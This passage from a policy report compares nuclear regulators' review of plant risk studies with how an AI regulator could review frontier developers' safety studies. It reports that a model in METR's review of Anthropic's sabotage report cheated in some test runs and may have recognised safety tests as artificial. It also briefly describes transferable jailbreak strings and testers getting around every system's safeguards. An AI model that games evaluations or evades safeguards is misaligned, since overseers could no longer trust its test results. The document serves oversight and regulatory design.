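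A team of outside analysts checks a plant's PRA against the standard and records its findings for the operator to resolve. The NRC endorsed this system, with some reservations, in Regulatory Guide 1.200, which it first issued for trial use in 2004. When an operator uses a peer-reviewed PRA to support a request, NRC staff can focus on the assumptions that matter to the request and the problems the reviewers found. This saves the agency a lot of work, but peer reviewers from the same industry may share its blind spots. A standard also works only when experts broadly agree on what good analysis looks like, and AI experts do not yet agree on this.

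The NRC also developed its own computer models of the plants, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk models. The Idaho team used them to calculate conditional core damage probabilities for its NRC study of human error. These models are simpler than many operators' own and depend on plant information from the operators, but the agency can use them to make its own risk estimates instead of accepting the operators' estimates.

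Although an AI regulator could not build its own copy of a frontier model, it could write its own tests, keep them secret, and run them on the developer's model with the developer's safeguards on. If the regulator's hired attackers get past a filter ten times as often as the developer's attackers did, the developer's study needs correcting, even if its method looked sound.

### What METR found in Anthropic's studies

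The best-documented outside reviews of an AI developer's study come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In February 2026 it began a three-week review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided five passages that it withheld from the public, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) also interviewed key employees.

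METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but disputed much of the evidence. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 for dangerous hidden goals, and METR thought the model might have recognised the tests as artificial. METR also noted misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though it had not checked the two models in quite the same way.

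The other main dispute was over what the model could do. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five had at first called this likely or already possible. Anthropic reported that all five had changed their answers after it contacted them.

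Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's comments, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had considered only one stage of training as a likely source of dangerous goals. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, so readers can see which objections the revision settled. Anthropic settled or softened other objections by answering METR privately. For instance, it disclosed that an automated scan of its training tasks had failed on 4 per cent of them and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand, which readers could not have learned from the public report. METR also recommended that Anthropic extend the monitoring of its coding tool from 10 per cent of use to nearly all of it, but every change METR lists was to the report's text.

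A second review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examined the survey more closely and found that the lowest answer employees could choose was a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 40 per cent would therefore have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. One of the five employees Anthropic contacted had never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR expected the company to correct this. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) says the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish the conclusion, although METR agreed with it for other reasons.

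Those reasons included METR's own tests and the lack of any reports since the model's release that it had automated an important field of research. In the first review, METR had also based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. Such post-release evidence is legitimate, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model.

METR's reading was more thorough than the NRC's usual first step, because METR saw unpublished evidence and had tested the model itself. But it was less independent, because Anthropic could veto publication of both reviews. Anthropic did not use the veto, and its confidentiality check led METR to reword only one minor point. METR wants future companies to be able to remove sensitive details but not to block a review, and a regulator should require this from the start. Disagreement need not delay a study either. After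 the pilot, Anthropic published its report alongside METR's review even though the two had not resolved every dispute.

### The September pledges so far

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The aim is to avoid a weakness of ordinary outside testing, which often starts just before a model's release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests miss dangers from internal use and gaps in a company's own controls.

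Anthropic acted before OpenAI, naming the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's work involves six people for four months. If they work full time, that is about 4,000 hours, or half of what the NRC expected an operator to spend on an entire plant examination.

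Independence is a harder problem than access. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

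Reviewers also need employees to talk to them. OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but one of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A reviewer who hears only from managers will learn little beyond what is already in the study, so the law should protect employees who answer a reviewer's questions.

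### Who could review with public authority

Among public bodies, the EU's AI Office is the best placed to review these studies. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it itself or appoint independent experts. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have the right kind of staff, but they test models under voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline to work with them. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but these will add little if the auditors check only that a company followed its own policy.

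Touzet and colleagues suggest that independent experts audit the developers' risk models. This is sensible as long as the regulator chooses the experts. An AI regulator could charge developers a fee to pay for the audits, and hire METR, Apollo or anyone else with the skills and no conflicting business interests. The NRC already recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, and those companies cannot choose a more lenient reviewer.

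### A reviewer's checklist

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. The following checklist applies that idea to a risk study.

| Question | Sign of failure | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Did the study change anything? | The company made no changes and cannot name any that it considered | Ask to see one change working |
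| Has anyone tested the safeguards? | The study credits a safeguard with no test record, or with tests on an older model | Repeat a test |
| Who wrote it? | None of the authors helps to run the system | Ask an engineer on duty to explain one sequence |
| Does it describe the live system? | The monitor covers a fraction of use, but the study treats it as covering everything | Compare the study with current settings and logs |
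| What do the safeguards share? | The dependency matrix is empty | Trace who can switch each safeguard off |
| Could the model recognise the tests? | The study reports clean results and never raises the question | Add tests built from real use |
| Could a survey have produced bad news? | The answers are too coarse, or managers questioned only the pessimists | Read the original answers |
| How hard did the company look? | It found nothing and gives no hours, methods or testers | Search independently for a few days |
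| Did the in-house reviewers object? | The study records no objections, or leaves them unanswered | Interview the reviewers alone |

A single sign does not prove that a study is bad. For example, a company may have little left to change because it fixed its worst problems before it started writing. Several signs together should lead to a visit.

Corvane, the invented developer, would do well on most of the list, and a careful reader of its study would notice the weakness in its stop command. But reading the study would not show whether the new night staff know how to use the separate password that Corvane promised, so the reviewer has to visit at 3 a.m. and ask them to stop the model.

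### How much to re-analyse

Repeating every study in full would be wasteful. If each review took as many hours as the NRC estimated for writing a plant examination, reviewing ten developers' studies would take 81,000 hours, or a year's work for about 40 people. Few people have the skills, and some of them would do more good fixing the faults inside the companies.

A regulator can learn a lot about a study by redoing a random sample of its analyses. Suppose a study contains 50 groups of accident sequences and the analysis of five is badly wrong. If the regulator redoes ten groups chosen at random, it has a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of the bad ones. A developer that doesn't know which ten the regulator will pick has a reason to do all 50 properly. Random selection can also catch the ordinary-looking errors that the NRC's method tended to miss. The regulator should then add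 to the sample any group with a surprising result or a safeguard that many other groups share.

The regulator would still read every study in full first and send the company written questions. The NRC's two years would be far too long, since the model might no longer be in use by then. METR's first review of Opus 4.6 suggests that a small team with good access can finish a reading in weeks, and the re-analysis could follow while the model is in use. If the reading exposes a serious weakness, the regulator should not wait for the re-analysis before acting.

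The regulator's final letter should also give more detail than the NRC's did. Readers can easily mistake a finding that a study "met the intent" for a finding that its results are right. METR avoided this by judging separately whether Anthropic had explained its evidence, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed. A regulator should do the same and list the claims its reviewers tested themselves, so that nobody assumes they tested the others.

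## Comparing developers and writing an industry-wide report

A regulator has to compare companies' studies to find out whether a weakness is unique to one company or common across the industry. The NRC did this for nuclear plants after each round of plant examinations and published the results in perspectives reports. An AI regulator could do the same, but it should not expect the companies' overall risk estimates to be comparable, because the nuclear plants' estimates were not, even among plants of the same design.

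### How the NRC compared 108 reactors

The first round produced 75 submissions covering 108 reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) synthesized them in NUREG-1560, *Individual plant examination program*, which it issued as a draft for public comment in late 1996 and in final form in December 1997. The final version covers the improvements operators had made, the plant features and assumptions that most affected the results, and the quality of the methods.

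The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft *Individual Plant Examination Program* (1996) describes a four-step method. Staff summarised the results, identified similarities and differences, assessed them, and separated findings that applied to many plants from those that applied to one.

To make the comparison manageable, Camp, Dingman and colleagues grouped the reactors by design in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*. In a boiling water reactor, the water around the core turns to steam and drives the turbine. In a pressurised water reactor, that water stays liquid and heats a separate supply in steam generators. The team divided the boiling water reactors into three groups by age of design, and the pressurised water reactors into five by manufacturer and, for Westinghouse plants, number of cooling loops. Within each group they compared accidents of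 the same type, such as station blackouts and coolant leaks. They attributed the differences to the plants' designs, the analysts' modelling assumptions, and the data.

Core damage frequencies varied widely. Camp and colleagues plotted those of boiling water reactors on a scale from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million per reactor-year. Most fell within a factor of ten of one another, but one plant with two reactors was far below the rest. Boiling water reactors had lower frequencies on average than pressurized water reactors because they have more systems for injecting water and can more easily reduce their pressure to use low-pressure pumps, but the results for the two types overlapped considerably.

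Among pressurised water reactors, Westinghouse's three-loop plants generally had the highest frequencies and Babcock & Wilcox's plants the lowest. But the gap between the two groups' averages was about as large as the spread within either group, so the manufacturer was a poor guide to a plant's result.

Much of the variation came from support systems that several safeguards share, such as electrical power, cooling water, ventilation and compressed air. These systems differed considerably between plants, even when the reactors were alike. For the same reason, an AI regulator should probably look at passwords, cloud accounts and staffing before it compares the models.

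### Separating real differences from artefacts

The most useful step in the NRC's method was asking why two results differed. The difference often came partly from the plants and partly from the analyses, as these examples from Camp and colleagues show.

| Result | Difference in the plants | Difference in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The oldest boiling water reactors had lower frequencies for some accidents | They have isolation condensers, which appear more reliable than the steam-driven pumps that replaced them | Some operators ignored leaks from pump seals that would defeat the condensers |
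| Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering plants had less risk from blackouts | Most have a different type of pump seal | The models used the industry's belief that these seals are less likely to leak |
| Some operators of pressurised water reactors found it unimportant for workers to switch to recirculated water after a leak | Larger tanks can postpone or avoid the switch | Some analysts assumed that workers would refill the tank instead |
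| Only about 20% of studies of boiling water reactors found it important for workers to block automatic depressurisation when the reactor fails to shut down | None identified | Many analysts gave this error a very low probability or left it out |

The last row shows why lists of important risks can mislead. An item may be missing from a company's list because the company has dealt with it or because nobody analysed it.

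The pump seals also affected the value of other improvements. At plants where the seals were unlikely to leak, a more reliable supply of water to the steam generators reduced the risk considerably. It reduced the risk less at many Westinghouse plants because a leaking seal could still lead to core damage. A regulator that recommended the same improvement everywhere would have wasted money at some plants.

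Human error was harder to compare. About 80 per cent of the studies of boiling water reactors found that it was important for workers to lower the reactor's pressure by hand when the high-pressure pumps fail. Operators' estimates of the chance that workers would fail to do this differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100, even in the middle of the range.

Camp and colleagues could explain much of the spread. For example, one low estimate from the Cooper plant covered a slow accident that gave workers up to four hours to respond. The lowest estimate, from Susquehanna, resulted directly from the method its analysts used. But they warned that similar estimates aren't necessarily right. If every operator assumes that its workers and procedures are average, the estimates will agree even if all of them are too optimistic. This could easily happen in AI, where companies borrow one another's tests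 and assumptions.

### What survived when the totals did not

The second round of examinations, on external events, gives even stronger reasons to distrust totals. NUREG-1742, the NRC's synthesis of the 70 submissions, reports core damage frequencies from fire ranging from 4 in 100 million to 2 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a factor of 5,000. One set of earthquake estimates varied by a factor of 300. The NRC staff did not try to compare the different hazards at each plant because the methods and the quality of the work varied too much.

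The choice of method could even make an operator look safer or more dangerous than it was. Operators that stopped after a quick screening for fire risks generally reported higher risk totals than those that did a detailed analysis. Ranking operators by these totals would therefore have partly ranked them by how much analysis they had done.

The studies agreed better on where the risk lay than on how large it was. The choice of fire method had little effect on which areas of a plant stood out, and the control room and switchgear rooms most often ranked highest. For earthquakes, operators could choose between rival estimates of how often strong shocks occur, and their choice changed the calculated frequency but had little effect on the ranking of the main contributors. This is good evidence for comparing AI developers by their weak points rather than by their total risk, although AI analysts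 may not agree even on the weak points.

Counting improvements was also informative. More than 90 per cent of operators in the second round had made or proposed changes. The NRC counted about 240 improvements related to fire, about 60 per cent of them to procedures and the rest to equipment. It counted another 64 for high winds, floods and similar hazards, even though no operator had reported a vulnerability to any of them. In the first round, too, operators had made or proposed improvements without reporting vulnerabilities, which only a fifth of plants declared.

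The operator of the Salem plant in New Jersey improved the seals on doors between two buildings to keep out floodwater. It estimated that this cut the core damage frequency from external events from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million per reactor-year. A thousandfold reduction from a few door seals is somewhat doubtful, but another operator with similar doors could make the same change without relying on the estimate. The NRC made this easier by publishing tables of each plant's improvements.

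These counts also have a weakness, because some operators included changes they had only proposed, sometimes without a firm commitment to carry them out, and others included work they had finished before the programme began. An AI regulator should count completed and promised changes separately and record when each company decided to make them.

### A database built on a common list

Finding every plant with a particular weakness is slow with paper reports, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also put the results of the first round into a database. Its user's guide, *Individual Plant Examination Database* (1997), calls a common list of systems the database's "backbone". Operators had different names for similar equipment, so the database matched each plant's system names to entries on the list.

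A user could then follow one system through several linked files. For emergency feedwater, which supplies the steam generators when the normal supply fails, the files showed:

- how many separate sets of equipment the plant had;
- which other systems they relied on;
- where the analysts had counted on feedwater to prevent core damage;
- which of the main accident sequences included its failure.

The NRC staff warned that comparisons could mislead users who overlooked differences between the analyses. One analyst might count on a fire pump to cool the core while another ignored an identical pump. The database therefore recorded which safeguards each analyst had counted on. But it contained only information from the operators' original submissions, which the staff had neither verified nor updated.

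An AI version could start with perhaps 20 entries, such as refusal training, filters on requests, filters on answers, account checks, monitoring and the stop command. Each developer would match its product names to the list. If someone found a fault in one type of filter, the regulator could quickly identify every company that relied on that type and every accident sequence in which it mattered. Unlike the NRC's database, this one would need regular updates, because a regulator using last year's list of filters would identify the wrong companies.

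### What the NRC did with the findings

Callan (1997), in *Quarterly Status for the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Implementation Plan*, described the next steps to the Commission. Callan was the agency's chief of operations. His staff had drawn up an initial list of follow-up work:

- They would look more closely at plants whose risk seemed to approach the NRC's goals for public health.
- They would consider compulsory changes at plants with an accident sequence more frequent than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or with a containment that had more than a one-in-ten chance of failing after core damage.
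- They would study problems that might affect many plants, including unreliable electricity grids, leaking pump seals and ruptured steam generator tubes.
- They would check whether operators had made the changes they reported.

The thresholds show how a regulator can use doubtful figures sensibly. The NRC treated a high figure as a reason for further analysis with better information, not as proof that the plant was unsafe. The check on promised changes came rather late, since some operators had submitted their studies more than five years earlier.

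Starting in June 1995, research staff also briefed inspectors at all four of the NRC's regional offices on the findings and showed them how to use the studies to decide what to inspect first. The Commission asked for faster progress in May 1997, but by October the staff had stopped the briefings on individual plants because many of the studies were out of date. Inspectors were to rely instead on specialist risk analysts and, where available, the operators' newer assessments.

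Reactors change slowly, yet within a few years the studies were too old for inspectors to rely on. This is probably what would worry an AI regulator most. The regulator would have to brief its inspectors while the AI models studied were still in use, even if the full synthesis was unfinished.

### Plants with one design and different numbers

Lochbaum tested the comparability of the plant examinations by looking at plants that should have had similar results. He chose three pairs:

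| Pair | What they shared | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|
| Callaway, Missouri, and Wolf Creek, Kansas | A standardised Westinghouse design | Some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to lead to core damage at Callaway |
| Indian Point 2 and 3, New York | A Westinghouse design and a site, but not an owner | An accident was more than 25% more likely at Indian Point 3 |
| Watts Bar and Sequoyah, Tennessee | A Westinghouse design and an owner | An accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar, then only twice as likely after recalculation |

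The Indian Point pair is weak evidence. The two results differ by only a quarter, which is surprisingly little for estimates like these, and the difference may partly reflect how different owners maintain their plants.

The gap between Callaway and Wolf Creek is harder to explain. Lochbaum calls the plants identical twins, so differences in their equipment are unlikely to account for a factor of 10 or 20. But he compares particular events. The plants' analysts may have put the same risk under different headings, so the total risks could be closer than the figures for those events. Differences in procedures or training might also explain part of the gap.

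The Watts Bar case is the most damaging because the plant's risk estimate changed so much. If Sequoyah's estimate stayed the same, the new calculation made Watts Bar look more than six times safer. The operator may have improved the plant in the meantime, but Lochbaum attributes the change to recalculation. A regulator that had ranked the plants on the first estimates would have directed its own attention and the public's concern using a figure that soon fell by more than 80 per cent.

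Lochbaum picked these cases to make a point, so they don't show how often similar plants had different results. Later standards for the calculations also addressed some of the problem. But the pairs show that plants with the same design, and even the same owner, had comparable numbers only if their analysts also made the same assumptions. Companies that build different AI models and choose their own tests are unlikely to produce more comparable results.

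### Trying each company's tests on the other's model

An AI regulator can run the same tests on different models. This is one advantage it has over the NRC, which could not put one company's reactor through another company's analysis.

Suppose that Corvane, the invented developer from earlier sections, reports that 1 per cent of hostile requests get past the safeguards on its model C4. Ostrey, another invented developer, reports 10 per cent for its own model, O2. Corvane's safeguards appear to be ten times better. The regulator then runs both companies' tests on both models and gets these failure rates:

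| Model | Corvane's tests | Ostrey's tests |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 1% | 6% |
| O2 | 2% | 10% |

On either set of tests, O2 fails up to twice as often as C4. Switching from Corvane's tests to Ostrey's multiplies the failure rate by five or six, so most of the tenfold gap comes from Ostrey's harder tests. Corvane has the better safeguards, but the original figures exaggerated its lead because Ostrey tested itself more severely.

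OpenAI and Anthropic showed that such an exchange is possible when they ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August 2025. They relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, so the results reflected the models more than the products customers used. A regulator should run the tests both with and without these safeguards, since a company may have a cautious model with a poor filter or the reverse.

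Exchanging tests does not help with estimates based on judgement, such as how many criminals will try to misuse a model. For these, the regulator could give every developer the same two-page description of an invented company and ask for a risk estimate. If the answers ranged from once in ten years to once in 1,000 years, readers would know that differences of this size between the companies' own studies might come entirely from differences between analysts. The exercise would take each company a few days, and the regulator could repeat it to see whether the estimates were converging.

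### What AI developers have in common

The NRC's groups worked reasonably well because each contained plants with similar equipment. AI developers have no equivalent of a Westinghouse three-loop reactor, but they have several other things in common.

Model architecture is too broad a category to be much use for grouping models, though it is the obvious candidate. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Grouping them together would be like grouping all water-cooled reactors. Two transformers can differ in size, training data and training methods, and companies keep many of those details secret.

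Models from different companies can share a weakness. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues searched for strings of text that would make small, openly available models answer harmful requests. Some of these strings also worked on commercial models from several companies, though much less well on some models than on others. Those models are long out of date, but the result is a good reason to take an attack that works on one company's model and try it on every other company's.

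Suppliers are a better basis for comparison because they resemble the reactors' support systems. By late 2025, Amazon and Microsoft had each agreed to supply computing to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers also rely on some of the same open-source software, and many buy chips from Nvidia. A shared supplier is not always a shared weakness, since a fault in one customer's account may not affect another's. A list of suppliers alone would therefore make the industry look more interdependent than it is, so the regulator should ask which safeguards would stop working if a supplier failed or an attacker broke into it.

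Several developers have used the same outside testers, such as METR and Apollo Research. This makes results easier to compare, but a test that misses a danger will miss it for every company that relies on the test. Thieves could also target a shared tester to steal from several developers at once, so the regulator's records should include incidents at contractors.

Safeguard methods are the most promising way to group developers. Several companies train models to refuse harmful requests, screen requests and answers with separate filters, and watch accounts for suspicious patterns. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI used separate filters to block help with biological weapons. The details differ and change often, but a regulator could ask useful questions about every such filter, such as whether it reads text hidden in images or how it handles a request spread across many conversations. These questions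 still apply when a company replaces the model behind the filter.

A developer would usually belong to several groups. Corvane might share a cloud provider with one competitor, a type of filter with another and a testing firm with a third. This helps because the regulator can compare C4's filter with similar filters and its shutdown procedure with those of companies that use the same cloud.

All these groups would be small. The NRC had 108 reactors, but its group of the oldest boiling water reactors contained only six, covered by five submissions. An AI regulator might receive ten studies altogether. If two of the three companies in a group have a problem, the regulator should report "two of three", because "67 per cent" suggests a pattern that so few cases can't establish. It should also avoid averages, which one unusual company could easily distort.

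### Borrowing a judgement from a similar model

The EU Code of Practice has a rule for similar models that resembles the NRC's allowance for using a similar plant's analysis. A company that has signed the Code can treat a model as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one for a particular risk. Among other benefits, it may then skip the outside evaluation the Code normally requires for that risk.

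The earlier model must already meet the Code's conditions for a safe reference model. The company must know enough about the earlier model's architecture, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. It must expect no materially different risk scenarios from the new model and know of no differences that would increase the risk. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on suitable benchmarks of dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

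Letting a company rely on an existing study of a similar model is a sensible way to avoid repeating work. A smaller, weaker version of a model the company has already examined usually doesn't need a full new study. The condition that the company know enough about both models to claim they are alike is particularly good. A company generally can't see enough of a competitor's model to make that claim, so it will usually have to compare the new model with one of its own.

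The benchmarks are the weak point. A low score shows that the new model knows less, or at least answered fewer questions correctly, but not that customers will use it the same way or that the old safeguards still work. Suppose Corvane releases a cheaper version of C4 that scores slightly lower on hacking tests but can run for days without supervision. A benchmark of short tasks would miss the longer running time, which is the most important change. The Code's condition about known differences should catch this case, but only if Corvane recognises that the running time matters.

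The regulator should add a short test of the safeguards as the company has set them up for the new model. It should also make sure that the reference model is always one that received a full assessment. If companies could compare each new model with the previous one, small increases would accumulate, and ten successive rises of 3 per cent would amount to a rise of 34 per cent.

The two plants in the Callaway case were built alike, yet their analysts reached very different figures. This suggests that similarity can justify borrowing another company's list of things that might go wrong, but that a company should still measure its own failure rates wherever it can.

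### What existing comparisons can show

Several organisations already compare AI developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares companies' policies, and its March 2025 edition covered twelve companies. Readers can see which companies describe dangerous capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, protection against model theft, or conditions for stopping development. But a policy shows what a company intends to do, and two companies with almost identical policies may have very different safeguards.

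The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on more than 100 experts to review the evidence on AI risks and ways to reduce them. Its second edition came out in February 2026. It is a good source for deciding which scenarios the regulator should ask about. However, it mostly synthesises published research and carries no power to demand a company's test records, so it can explain how a type of safeguard tends to fail but cannot establish which companies have fixed the problem.

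In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Public grades are worthwhile because they can embarrass a company into publishing a missing policy. But a single grade combines very different subjects, from whistleblowing rules to work on existential risk, so a company could raise its grade with better documents even if its night staff still had no way to stop a model.

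The closest official equivalent to a perspectives report is probably the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which draws on the institute's tests of more than 30 models. Its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but the effort varied. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to find a general method of getting help with biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. The comparison is useful because the same organisation did both tests and reported a measure engineers can understand. However, the time also depends on the testers' skill, so a stronger team might narrow the gap.

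The institute did not set out to synthesise the developers' own risk studies, so its report does not cover the assumptions in those studies or all the changes that companies made as a result. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of reported safety incidents, but it need not summarise the assessments of internal use that large developers also send it. A regulator that already receives such assessments could synthesise them with little extra work.

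### A table of contents for an AI perspectives report

The NRC's draft is a good model for the order of chapters. Its second volume began with weaknesses and improvements and presented core damage frequencies two chapters later. An AI report could follow the outline below, which uses invented examples.

| Chapter | Contents | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | Who reported, on which models and by what date; what is missing | Eight developers reported by 1 June. Two left out internal use |
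| 2. Changes | Fixes that companies have made, promised or rejected, with reasons | Four developers gave the stop command its own password. A fifth missed its deadline |
| 3. Scenarios | The accident sequences that companies reported for each class of risk, and why the answers differ | Six developers reported a night-time break-in. Two did not, because they count on night staff whom nobody has tested |
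| 4. Safeguards | Groups of similar safeguards, how each group fails, and what its members rely on | Three filters stop working if the same login service fails |
| 5. People | Actions that the studies count on staff to take | All eight rely on somebody to read alerts. Three have timed how long it takes |
| 6. Stopping a model | The regulator's own timed drills | Times ranged from 4 minutes to 2 hours |
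| 7. Methods | Exchanged tests, the common written case and the hours of expert testing | The choice of tests affected failure rates more than the choice of model |
| 8. Follow-up | What the regulator will do, to whom and by when | All eight must report by 1 August which safeguards share a password |
| Appendices | A table for each developer, its comments and the regulator's replies | Corvane disputes one drill result, and the regulator will repeat the drill |

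Chapters 3 and 4 would contain most of the analysis. For every important difference, the authors should state whether it comes from the companies' systems, their assumptions or their data. They should also be free to write that they don't know. NRC staff did this when they found that older and newer reactors had similar estimates of fire risk. They suggested that upgrades to the older plants might be the reason but said they could not establish this from their reviews.

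The report should leave out total risk figures for companies and any rankings based on them. Some people will reasonably object that rankings put pressure on the worst companies, while a long list of qualified findings does not. The drills in chapter 6 partly answer this objection. If the regulator times every company in the same way, it can rank them by how long they take to stop a model, placing a developer that takes four minutes above one that takes two hours. It could also rank the results of filter tests if its own staff ran them under the same conditions. Companies' estimates of how often their models will cause a disaster are not comparable in this way.

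The regulator would need to publish the report every year, with a fixed cut-off date so that readers know which models it covers. It should share urgent findings with developers without waiting for the report. If its staff discover in March that three companies' filters depend on the same login service, they should write to every developer that month and use the report to record who fixed the problem.

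## Publishing the studies and letting outsiders challenge them

An annual report gives the regulator's conclusions about the industry. Outsiders need the underlying studies to check those conclusions, and they need someone who is required to respond if they think a study is wrong. In the 1990s, the public could read the nuclear plant examinations but could not demand a hearing on them. Today's AI laws let the public read less and also give outsiders no right to a hearing.

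### How the public copies went out of date

Operators submitted their plant examinations in the early 1990s, and the NRC put them in its Public Document Room, where anyone could read them. Lochbaum found them easy to obtain in 2000, but nobody had updated them to reflect new information or changes to the plants. Operators wrote newer risk studies when they altered their plants but usually didn't send these to the NRC, so a company's engineers could work from a current study while the public had one that was several years old.

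This weakened outside criticism, because a critic who found a flaw in the public copy could not tell whether the operator had since corrected it, and the operator could dismiss the criticism as outdated without showing anyone the newer study.

Public access to NRC documents then shrank. The agency took its website offline in October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, and restored it in stages after screening documents for details that could help an attacker. In October 2004 it closed its online document library for another security review. It is unclear how many plant examinations the NRC withheld, but a study that ranks the failures most likely to damage a reactor core would be an obvious one to withhold. The agency had released the studies without first separating what a plant's neighbours needed to know from what a saboteur could use. An AI regulator should decide how to separate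 the two before the first study arrives, because it can't take back a document that people have already copied.

### What AI developers may withhold

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can do so safely, and keep the full text for five years, but nobody has to approve the redactions. Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

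In the EU, a developer that has signed the Code of Practice sends its full model report to the AI Office. It publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, which leaves it some room to argue that no summary is necessary. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and the developer may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective.

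Trade secrets are the most worrying ground for redaction because a company could cite them to hide embarrassing results. It may want to withhold its filter's failure rate, for example, though a competitor could not build a better filter from that number. The regulator should decide disputed redactions itself. Its letter on each study should also state whether the redacted passages would change a reader's view of the risk. METR could make that kind of judgement about Anthropic's sabotage report because it had read the redacted passages.

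Both sets of rules deal with outdated studies better than the NRC did. Under the Code, a company normally updates its report on its most capable models at least every six months, and California's duty applies again with each new model. A report can still describe filters that the company replaced last week. Each published study should open with the model versions it covers, the date of the evidence, and any important changes since. Old studies should stay online, marked as out of date, because outsiders need them to check whether a company kept its promises.

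### Three levels of access

An AI scheme should keep the NRC's division between the submitted report and the retained file, but split the report into a part for the public and a part for the regulator. Corvane, the invented developer, might divide its material on the model C4 like this:

| Level | Contents | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Every group of scenarios and its end state; what each safeguard does, when staff last tested it and how often it failed; times from shutdown drills; promised changes and their dates; the in-house reviewers' objections | Anyone |
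| Regulator only | The full dependency matrix; how an attacker could exploit a weakness that Corvane has not yet fixed; the unredacted text | The regulator's staff and contractors, and outside experts whom the regulator admits under a confidentiality agreement |
| On site | Transcripts that could help somebody build a weapon; detailed logs and settings; the preserved copy of C4 | The regulator's reviewers, at Corvane's offices |

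Material should be able to move up the table to wider release over time. Corvane has a good reason to hide the details of a weakness, but only until it fixes the problem. If it has not done so after 90 days, the regulator should consider publishing a general description so that customers can protect themselves and Corvane has a reason to hurry.

Developers will object that publication makes engineers less candid, since a lawyer in a later lawsuit could quote any weakness they admit. This is a real drawback, but the plant examinations can't show how large it is, because the few operators that declared a vulnerability and the many that didn't all expected the public to read their reports. Publishing the list of changes instead of a list of admitted weaknesses would reduce the loss of candor.

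### How an outsider gets a hearing on a reactor

American nuclear law gives outsiders a right that no AI law offers. Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act, reproduced in govinfo's *Hearings and judicial review*, requires the Commission to grant a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected" by certain proceedings and to admit that person as a party. These proceedings are those for granting, suspending, revoking or amending a licence or construction permit, transferring control, making rules about licence holders' activities, and resolving a few disputes about payments.

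Outsiders need more than an affected interest to get a hearing. In 1974, a federal appeals court rejected petitioners' argument that the Atomic Energy Commission could not legally demand anything more, according to ELR's *BPI v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1974). The court held that the right to a hearing must yield somewhat to the agency's power to write procedural rules.

Those rules, set out in the eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability*, first require a petitioner to show standing by explaining what property, financial or other interest it has and how the decision could affect it. In reactor licensing cases, the NRC usually presumes standing for people who live within about 50 miles. A state, local government or Native American tribe with the reactor inside its boundaries has standing automatically. A petitioner without standing can still ask to join a hearing that someone else has obtained.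 The NRC then weighs how much the petitioner would help build a sound record against the risk of delay or broadening the dispute.

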